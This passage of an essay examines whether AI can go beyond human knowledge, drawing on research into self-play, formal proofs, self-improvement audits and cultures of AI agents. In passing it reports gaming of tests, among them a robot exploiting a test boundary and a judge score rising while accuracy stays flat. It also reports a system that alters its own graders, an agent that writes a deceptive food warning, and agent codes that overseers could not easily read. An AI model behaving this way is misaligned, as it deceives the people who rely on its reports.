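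Newer models have closed most of these gaps. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new problems like the teapot one, so that models couldn't have seen the answers, and gave each four options instead of three. When the prompt told GPT-4o to assess each object before choosing, it got 85% right, less than one percentage point below the score of 100 British adults. When it had to name an object straight away, it scored 12 to 14 points lower than the adults. Some of the gap in 2023 may therefore have come from how researchers asked the question. Gjerde and colleagues also point out that in 2023 GPT-4 scored closer to the children than the children did to the adults, and that nobody took the children's lower scores as evidence that children can't innovate.

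Samiei and colleagues gave models the same machine puzzle as their human participants and let the models choose their own tests. The puzzle has four objects and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials when the machine needed a combination, and in all 24 when one object was enough. Adults who ran their own tests managed 34 of 51 and 48 of 51, respectively. Samiei and colleagues stress that models still fall short of the best humans on the harder version, but they define the best humans as people with perfect scores, which no model could beat.

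Other models did much worse, and one from DeepSeek solved only one of the 24 harder trials. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models, like adults, tend to assume a single object is enough, whereas young children are more open-minded. Models may have learned this tendency from adults' writing.

In these puzzles, the model is told that there is something to discover. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models look for a better method when nobody asks them to. In its game, a model has to open about ten locked doors. Each time it examines a door, it finds a key to a random door, which may be a key it already has. Collecting all ten keys this way takes about 29 examinations on average, and opening the doors takes ten more actions. The model has 47 actions in total. It also finds parts, and combining the right two makes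 a machine that produces the key to any door.

Larger models generally won more often, but they were less likely to build the machine once they had the parts. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This fits Gopnik's worry that models rely on methods they already have. It may also be partly because a model that is good at collecting keys has less reason to look for a shortcut.

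The 2023 conclusion may still be right about training on text alone. GPT-5's results don't test it, because developers have since trained models extensively on tasks with automatic scoring. But if what the earlier models lacked was practice with feedback, developers can supply it, and the 2023 conclusion is then weak evidence for a limit on AI.

### Collins and tacit knowledge

Reading cannot transfer knowledge that people never wrote down. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, has long argued that this is a serious obstacle for AI. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he argued in 1990 that programs built from experts' rules could not hold knowledge that exists in social practice.

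Collins's 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence* extended the argument to neural networks. Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, summarises Collins as arguing that finding statistical patterns in data could never produce a mastery of human language. In this view, an AI would have to take part in society, and might even need a body to do things like share a meal. To show what pattern-matching lacked, Collins used Google Translate to translate a cricketer's phrase, "I field at short leg", into French and back, and got "I plant with short leg".

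Collins predicted that AI would need to take part in society to master language. Timms (2018), in *Computer says*, describes the opposite dependence, with AI unable to embed itself in human culture until it can use language as flexibly as people do. If both are right, a machine can acquire neither language nor culture without already having the other. Developers got around this by training on text, and within five years chatbots were writing fluently about almost anything without having lived among people. Collins's prediction was therefore wrong, at least for written language.

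Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that the new systems are embedded in language in a much more human way than earlier ones were. He now emphasises what they miss by starting with text. In his account, small children learn what truth is because their families call the same things by the same names every day, and they encounter the wider world's disagreements only later. A model, he argues, is exposed to every opinion on the internet at once, with nothing to mark which ones to trust.

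He connects this with the way chatbots make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six of his books. One had a wrong title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. He imagines a baby born able to read whose only introduction to the world is the internet, and he thinks it wouldn't form a stable picture of the world either, so his argument doesn't depend on machines lacking consciousness. He allows that AI might eventually get something like a childhood if it learns to understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

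*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) examines the research frontier, which matters more for self-improvement. Collins once showed gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked their methods. One of the physicists called it professionally done, but they ignored it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and it resembled other papers by opponents of relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that such judgements come from years of conversation within small groups of experts, and that language models can't access these conversations.

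An AI could check several of the physicists' reasons, such as the author's record and who cites the journal. Experts also need a feel for what to ignore, partly because they can't read everything. A system that can read every paper and test some of the claims needs that feel less. But no one can test every idea for building a better AI, so it would still be valuable to have some sense of which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute in fields with settled methods, such as molecular biology.

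Collins and Thorne also doubt that better answers show better reasoning. They use the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In 2023, ChatGPT failed on an altered version of the puzzle, but later models got it right. Collins and Thorne say this happened because people had written about the altered version by then, or because developers had corrected the answer by hand. They wrote a new version that models again answered very differently from people, and predicted that models would soon answer it as people do, for the same reasons.

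Some improvements may well come from answers that were already in the training text. But if every success is explained this way, no success on a published puzzle could count against the explanation, so problems that nobody has solved are a better test.

Part of the dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" means. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which is unstated rules that shape what a system does. A model that writes grammatically without listing the rules of grammar might qualify. Collins uses the term for knowledge that a group shares and that people get by joining it. A model could have plenty of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense and still lack what the physicists tell each other over coffee.

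### Training on a model's own output

If developers run short of human text, they can have models write more, but each model may lose a little of what the last one learned. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare fact. If a model reproduces that proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. Then neither the successor nor any later model can learn it. Henrich gives a similar explanation for Tasmania's loss of bone tools.

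In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this problem, known as *model collapse*. They trained a small language model on text generated by its predecessor and repeated this several times. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round.

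Developers don't normally throw away their human text, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year how much this matters. They analysed a simple statistical model that learns from its own output. If new data replaces the old each time, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times as large. If the new data is added to the old, the error after *n* rounds is at most this many times the original:

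1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

That comes to about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues then found that, in the setting they analysed, as little as 1% of artificial data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. This plateau is much less serious than a model's output degenerating into nonsense, but it would matter to anyone relying on more data for progress.

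These results mostly concern unchecked output. If a proof checker filters out invalid proofs, training on the rest can give a model abilities it didn't reliably have before. Model collapse is a good reason not to train on unfiltered output alone, but it doesn't show that AI can learn only from people.

### Whether scarce data would stop an explosion

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, considers what happens when AI does most AI research and human writing becomes less useful. Forethought expects two main drawbacks.

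Better data gets harder to find as AI improves. Developers can now raise the quality of their data by removing bad text or paying experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it has nobody better to copy and would have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer.

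Forethought calls the other problem a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer, the design behind most of them, partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Adding one paper about the new design to the training data won't help much, because models need many varied examples. AI could write the examples, but that takes time and computing power. Forethought also notes that purely artificial data often works less well than a mix that includes some human text.

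Forethought argues that both obstacles slow progress but don't stop it from accelerating, because they make every stage harder by about the same proportion. Suppose that without them the first big advance would take 12 months, the next six, the next three and so on, for a total of just under 24 months. If every advance takes 50% longer, the total rises to just under 36 months, but each advance still takes half as long as the one before.

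The argument depends on the penalty staying about the same. If it doubled with each advance, every advance would take as long as the first and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought expects a constant penalty because every new design starts without a library of human writing. That seems right for the paradigm tax but less clearly so for data quality, because checking whether an example is good may get harder as the work moves further beyond what anyone understands.

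Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the period before AI can do AI research by itself, when shortages could cause significant delays. There is plenty of computer code to learn from, but much less data showing how a good researcher decides what to try. Forethought treats computing power as a separate problem and thinks a shortage could plausibly prevent an explosion.

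For work outside AI research, Forethought proposes recording what people do. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. The recordings would also capture some of the conversation that Collins says models don't have access to. Companies might refuse to share them, since their knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. For skills specific to one role, the AI would have to follow the person who does the job, as an apprentice does. Collins said in 2018 that machines would need something close to this, but Forethought expects it to be quick, and guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

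## How AI can make its own training environments

An AI that learns from recordings of people at work still needs those people. It might depend on them less if it could generate its own setting to learn from. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2017, did this for the board game Go, and Yudkowsky cited it later that year in arguing against Chollet.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

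Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a version that began with random weights and played only against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Both improve in a cycle:

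1. From the current position, the program searches 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. It plays one of the moves that the search tried most often, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its predictions closer to the actual results.
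5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next 25,000 games.

The search picks the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes or the search has rarely tried:

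U = *c* × P × √(tries of all moves) / (1 + tries of this move)

P is the probability the network gives the move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. One move has had 80 tries, with a P of 0.6 and a Q of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57. Another has had only five, with a P of 0.1 and a Q of 0.45, so its total is 0.45 + 0.17 = 0.62. The search tries the second move next, although it looks slightly worse so far.

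Training then reduces this quantity, plus a small penalty for large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction. Predicting 0.2 before a win adds 0.64, while predicting 0.9 adds 0.01. The second part compares π, the share of the search's tries that went to each move, with p, the network's probability for that move, and is smallest when the two match.

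The cycle works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training teaches the network some of what the search found, so the next search starts from better guesses. The only outside information comes from the rules of the game.

| Training run | Games against itself | Opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 100–0 |
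| 40 days, with a larger network | 29 million | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 89–11 |

A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play 4.9 million.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. Imitation helped the network at first but later limited how well it played. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later preferred previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

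### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into their program. It was given the exact rules, which it used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. They chose a scoring system that gives a definite result even if play stops early, since the usual human systems don't. They arranged the network's input as a grid like the board, and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change the game.

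People also designed the learning algorithm and borrowed the network's structure from image recognition. Training the network took 64 graphics processors and 19 other servers. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go but not at designing Go programs, because its training method stayed fixed. It therefore isn't an example of recursive self-improvement.

People made the environment that AlphaGo Zero trained in, but the rules of Go fit on a page. The system's results show that, at least in Go, AI can improve far beyond what people already knew.

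The rules of Go also gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect simulator, which is harder to find elsewhere. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems" such as protein folding and the search for new materials. The easiest step was to other board games, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extends the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without adding expert knowledge of either game.

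### From games to proofs

Mathematics also has exact rules. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs, and a small program can check every step of them, so an AI system can learn from whether its proofs pass.

A system that learns to prove things needs a large supply of problems, because mathematics has no single starting point like the empty board in Go. To train DeepMind's AlphaProof, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million statements in the formal language Lean (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). Mistranslations were still useful. If "the sum of two odd numbers is even" lost the word "odd", AlphaProof could learn from disproving it.

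AlphaProof can also make its own practice material for a problem it can't solve. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them as well as the original. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, ordinary search solved 43.7% with 12 hours of chip time per problem. Practising on variants raised this to 58.3%, but used a thousand times as much computing.

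At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. It needed two to three days for each. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal.

People supplied much more for AlphaProof than for Go. They wrote the original million problems, and the system first trained on a large body of mathematical text and code and on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematics requires new ones and a sense of which are interesting.

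### Tasks and worlds that AI makes up

Some AI systems no longer need people to write their training problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes one such system, R-Zero, which makes two models from one language model: a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that attempts them. If the Solver always succeeds or always fails at a problem, training can't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. The Challenger therefore learns to set problems at the limit of what the Solver can do. A related system, Agent0, does the same for tasks that require tools.

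These systems usually start from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human text, so they inherit far more than AlphaGo Zero did, even though researchers describe them as using "zero data". They are also unstable. A Challenger can settle on a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, which leaves the Solver with little new to learn. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study which found that such training tends to collapse unless developers control what enters the training data and tie the rewards to something outside the models.

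AI can also generate virtual worlds for agents to act in. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, turns a written description into a world that an agent can explore. Developers can make many such worlds without building anything physical, but an agent will also learn from the worlds' inaccuracies. If dropped cups never break in the generated world, the agent has no reason to learn to hold them carefully.

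### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running short, and that imitating people wouldn't produce superhuman ability in many important areas anyway.

Silver and Sutton mainly object to training in which people rate an AI's answers before anyone has tried them, because an AI trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters underestimate. They would use measured results instead. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. People would still choose the goal and could adjust how the system combines the measurements.

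Silver and Sutton also imagine training an AI on human reasoning from the past. An AI trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton expect an AI to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

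Chollet could accept nearly all of this, since Silver and Sutton agree that a mind needs an environment. They conclude that developers should connect AI to one, but they don't show how quickly it would then learn. A health assistant must wait six months to find out how someone is doing six months later, however many copies of it are running. Silver and Sutton also accept that the systems that mastered games did not progress from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended real-world problems. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on these ideas.

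### What AI had proved by late 2026

Mathematics doesn't have to wait for the world in this way, and in 2026 AI settled several of its well-known open problems.

Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a rule that uses polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another passes a certain test, another set of polynomials can reverse it. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that the counterexample is a rule in three dimensions that passes the test but can't be reversed. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculation, without knowing how Alpöge and the model found it.

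The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which are rules for moving every point in a space. Spinning a ball, for example, moves most lines through its centre but leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, must similarly keep the points in some smaller part of the space within that part. In December, Anthropic published a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. A Lean version of it passed three separate proof checkers in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

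Claude had earlier work to build on. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces, but they had not settled the question for Hilbert spaces. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the solution takes only five pages. It needed no new experiment or faster computer, so mathematicians had been missing the idea for it.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported on his blog. The result can be stated using two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each has about 2.4 quintillion terms when written out in full, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that no method using only additions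 and multiplications stays similarly manageable for the permanent as the grid grows. An impossibility proof like this has to cover every such method, whereas a counterexample needs only one case. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and both proofs have versions in Lean.

Another result shows how much AI can do with knowledge that people already have. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, mostly by combining existing papers in a new way, as Anthropic describes. It wrote 31 million word fragments over two sessions. In November 2026, people working with AI proved the whole hypothesis.

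These systems got their definitions, methods and problems from people, but not the answers. Training on human culture therefore does not stop an AI from going beyond it in mathematics.

AI still fails often, but with a proof checker, nobody has to read hundreds of wrong proofs to find the right ones. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a DeepMind agent that attempted 353 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper reports that the agent solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It failed on the rest, more than 97% of the total.

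### The signal that replaces human judgement

As Salvaggio noted, each automated signal of improvement replaces someone's judgement. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that the quality of this signal sets the system's ceiling. They rank such signals by reliability:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal check | A proof checker | Works only on precisely stated problems |
| Running the work | Software tests | Wrong code can still pass |
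| A trained judge | A model that grades essays | Training can exploit the judge's mistakes |
| The model's own confidence | How often its answers agree | It may be confidently wrong |

One literature review found that self-improvement has been strongest where the signals are most reliable, though it describes this as a pattern in the papers reviewed and not a measured law. It cites an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round helped them make progress again.

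The quality of the training signal limits how capable a system can become, but a good signal doesn't guarantee that the system will reach that limit. AlphaProof had a perfect proof checker at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and still solved neither of the combinatorics problems, because a checker can reward only the proofs that a system finds.

Good signals are scarcest for tasks such as writing, conversation and choosing what to research. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a test in which 12 leading models judged 1,099 research proposals that expert reviewers had already assessed. The models were consistently too optimistic. Even with an accurate signal, a system can keep improving at a task that is no longer worth doing. Checking its answers would not reveal this, because the problem is the choice of task.

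### Whether AI can build new verifiers

If the quality of the verifier limits self-improvement, an AI that could build better verifiers could raise its own limit. Software is the simplest case. In *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote descriptions of existing programs and then recreated the programs from the descriptions alone. A model wrote tests for the recreated code, and the system kept only the tests that the original programs passed. When the new code failed a test, the agent revised its description. With one Claude model, the system reached a 94.9% success rate.

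No person had to write these tests, but they depend on a program that already works. They check whether new code does what the old code did, so they can't show whether a program that nobody has written yet would be good.

Translating mathematics into Lean also extends what computers can check. A proof checker confirms that a proof matches the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original question. This is why *Go Check Yourself* examined whether Anthropic's Lean statement was about Hilbert spaces, and confirmed that it was.

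An AI can sometimes notice that its measure of progress has become unreliable. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, which improved a language model over several weeks with no person involved. Its internal score kept reaching new highs while its position on a public leaderboard didn't improve. The system began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign, and finished eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries. It could detect the problem only because other people ran a leaderboard it could check its score against.

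The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further and changes its own graders, checking each new one against a fixed reference. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out that one of these graders was also part of the panel that scored its final proof-writing system. Without that grader's marks, the system scored 4.03, and a human-designed system scored 4.08. AI can therefore build useful verifiers, but in all these cases something outside the system keeps them accurate.

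### Auditing the claims of self-improvement

As of October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng had examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Ninety of the studies describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

| What the studies report | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Results on tasks that played no part in choosing the improvements | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| At least two full runs of the process, with independent checks of the results | 20 of 90 (22%) |
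| A fair test of whether the system had become better at making improvements | 4 of the 26 that claim this (15%) |

Even these figures may be too high. An AI assistant read the papers first, and a person then independently read a random sample of 30. When the two disagreed, a third reader agreed with the person in 174 of 177 cases. In the checked sample, the first two shares fall to 45% and 14%.

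Testing on fresh tasks matters because a system can appear to improve through luck. Suppose it tries 99 changes that make no difference, and keeps any change that beats its best score so far. If the scores vary at random, the first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of setting a new best, and so on. Adding 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 gives about 4.2, so the system will on average appear to improve about four times without getting any better.

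Some real systems have gone wrong in similar ways. A robot went through 123 rounds of changes that passed its tests but never succeeded at the task it was meant to learn. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the region the test counted as a success. In another study, the pass rate given by a model's own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy on hidden answers stayed at 20%. A third system improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the programming tasks it practised on, but improved by only 10 and 13 percentage points on two other sets.

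An intelligence explosion also requires the improving process itself to get better. A fair test gives an earlier and a later version of that process identical copies of a system and the same budget, then compares the results. In one such test, of a system called MetaRSI, the later version raised performance by 7.2 points and the earlier one by 4.9. Two of the other three studies also favoured the later version, and the third had mixed results. In a separate comparison, an AI-discovered improver and a human-designed one virtually tied, at 0.780 to 0.782.

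A few systems have become better at making improvements, at least over a step or two. The audit covers only published research, so it can't show what AI companies have achieved in private. To find out whether the gains build on each other, researchers would have to repeat the test over many generations and see whether each new improver's advantage grows or shrinks.

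## Whether populations of AI agents can build a culture of their own

An AI that trains in an environment of its own making is still one system, and critics such as Chiang expect progress to come from many minds. A third reply is that this is true, but AI can also consist of many minds. If human knowledge grows because people copy, vary and combine each other's methods, a large group of AI agents might build a culture in the same way, and perhaps much faster.

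### Patel's case and Henrich's worries

Patel put this case to Henrich in their 2025 conversation. He imagined future AI systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer. Developers could copy such a system with everything it knows, making as many copies as the available computers can run. The copies might also exchange their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. Patel suggested that people would look to them like the isolated Tasmanians.

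He gave the example of a very effective company, such as SpaceX in its best years. Nobody knows exactly how to reproduce its culture elsewhere, and the culture tends to fade as people leave. If the whole company consisted of AIs, its owner could copy it a thousand times, try changes in some of the copies and keep whatever worked best.

Henrich thought AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but he worried that such a system would lack the accidents and shocks behind much human innovation. Many human innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings. In Silicon Valley, for example, companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force people to try new things, so a uniform system that never suffered such shocks might stop changing. Even a perfectly copied practice may no longer work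 ten years later, when conditions have changed. Henrich suggested that keeping many different versions could solve this last problem.

Patel pointed out that language models already make many mistakes, and Henrich agreed that there might be a way to use them. Random errors are easy to add to software, but it is hard to recognise the rare useful one. In Henrich's account of human crafts, this happened slowly, as people copied whoever was doing well.

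In Henrich's model, near-perfect copying would bring the copying loss α close to zero. Even a tiny population of agents could then improve, but only if they didn't all make the same attempts.

### What agents lose when they pass on notes

Copying a model's weights doesn't copy what an agent has learned during a long task. Agents often pass this knowledge on as a short written summary, and Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much gets lost.

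Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, and pressing one button allows a short time to complete the task with the other. An agent explores until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that ends the attempt. The next attempt has the same rules but a different starting position, so only knowledge of the rules carries over. One model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help, and in 95.8% after reading a statement of the rules no longer than 300 characters.

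Liu then compared one agent that made eight attempts and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents, each of which made one attempt and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight attempts, the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four.

A chain whose members received the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents caused none of this loss. Most of it came from summarising summaries. In the worlds where the loss was greatest, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of it when the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier attempts, even though the notes were no longer. A rule may become clear only after several attempts, and by then a chain of short notes has lost the evidence for it.

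This result partly supports Patel, since computers can keep complete records much more easily than people can. But a record of months of research may be too long for an agent to read each time, and stronger models don't avoid this problem. They lose little in worlds they find easy, but they lose the most in worlds they can only just work out, and research on better AI is likely to be about that hard for them.

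### A world where notes outlive their writers

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes an attempt to let agents build up a culture over many generations. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must find food. They live for at most 100 steps, can produce offspring, and can leave written notes that others may read, change or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of the experiment five times each, with up to 3,000 steps per run, and used Claude models to work out which notes built on earlier ones.

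| Version | Average survival of the population, in steps | Notes per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with scarce food and readable notes | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents told only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Notes that nobody could read | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents instructed to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to look for food and soon died out. In the standard version, the longest chain of notes that built on each other averaged 175, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. One such chain began with greetings and offers to cooperate and led to a detailed plan for sharing energy. But one agent wrote a false warning that there was little food in the south, hoping to keep the others away.

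These agents accumulated a body of writing, but the study doesn't show that it made them more capable. The populations that couldn't read each other's notes survived the longest. In the standard version, only about one note in 250 scored medium or high for novelty. The researchers didn't test whether later generations were better at anything than earlier ones. A line of 175 notes about cooperation could grow without helping anyone, unlike cassava processing, which spread because it kept people healthy.

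### A language that weaker models could learn

An invention is easier to assess if it has a clear use. *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of agents a reason to invent a shorter language by limiting the number of characters each pair can use in its messages. One agent sees the symptoms of an imaginary alien, and the other has the instructions for treating it. The instructions change every round, so the agents can't just memorise them.

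With 2,000 characters per round, the agents wrote in English and succeeded about 92% of the time. With 150, some pairs developed codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Across 120 runs with three leading models, the messages moved furthest from English when the character limit was low and the agents could also talk between rounds about what had gone wrong. Even then, most attempts at the task failed. Two weaker models never developed a code and never succeeded with 150 characters.

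The researchers then replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that hadn't seen the discussions. Newcomers did better when they could read more of the earlier rounds, and they asked about codes they didn't understand, with messages such as "P7?". Llama 3.3, one of the models that had never developed a code, learned some of the codes Claude Sonnet had invented. It succeeded much less often than the stronger models but did reasonably well in a few runs.

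An agent can therefore use an invention that it couldn't have produced, as most people do with algebra. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the "requisite ingredients" for cumulative culture. That seems right, but they have shown only a single handover. To demonstrate accumulation, they would also have to show that newcomers improve a code and that later newcomers inherit the improvement. People would struggle to read many of these codes, so a culture that develops this way could be hard to supervise.

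### Over a million agents on one website

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had more than a million accounts. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the site to check whether a very large group of agents is more capable than its best member. They posted 2,158 extremely difficult exam questions and waited for the agents to discuss them.

Nobody commented on 98.4% of the posts. The discussions reached the right answer to three questions, or 0.14%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that most often ran the site's agents, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly when working alone.

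Those figures mostly show that the agents ignored the questions. For the 35 questions that received comments, the discussions produced three correct answers, while GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude got seven. GPT-5.2 also got only three right in a second run on the same questions, so the sample is too small to show that discussion made the agents worse, and it gives no sign that discussion made them better. More than three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

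Li and colleagues also tried much easier tasks. They posted school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Agents did not reply to 93 of the 103 problems, but 11 of their 12 attempts at the rest were correct. In a third test, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and continue the count. Most of these posts got no reply either, and only six of the 17 replies gave the right number.

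So the agents were often able to combine information but rarely did, and they had no particular reason to. Over a million people on a social network would probably ignore most exam questions too, and that wouldn't show that people can't do science together.

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* that the pattern of interaction on Moltbook limits what its agents can do as a group, however capable each one is. A few prominent agents attract comments from others that don't interact among themselves.

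Their experiments support this less strongly than they suggest. In 1,040 simulations, they studied how a convention spreads among 100 simple agents. In some, agents met in threes and could adopt the convention only if most of their group already had it. The convention then died out if 5% of agents started with it but reached 97% if 15% did. That jump follows largely from the majority rule. When agents met in pairs and could adopt the convention from a single partner, it reached about 91% even if only 5% started with it.

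Lu and colleagues arranged 22 language models in groups and found that a measure of equal participation was the same for every model. But they had chosen the members of each group themselves, so the model could hardly have affected this measure. Under the same conditions, the share of agents that adopted a convention ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement on a convention, not joint problem-solving.

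Moltbook may also be a poor example of an AI society. Only about 174,000 of its 1.6 million registered agents appear in the data that Lu and colleagues analysed, and about two-thirds of those showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no valid AI agent society exists yet, because its members would need their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and lasting contact on a large scale. A team of agents all working towards one goal would not qualify, but a company that wants to speed up AI research might well prefer such a team.

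### When more sophisticated agents do worse together

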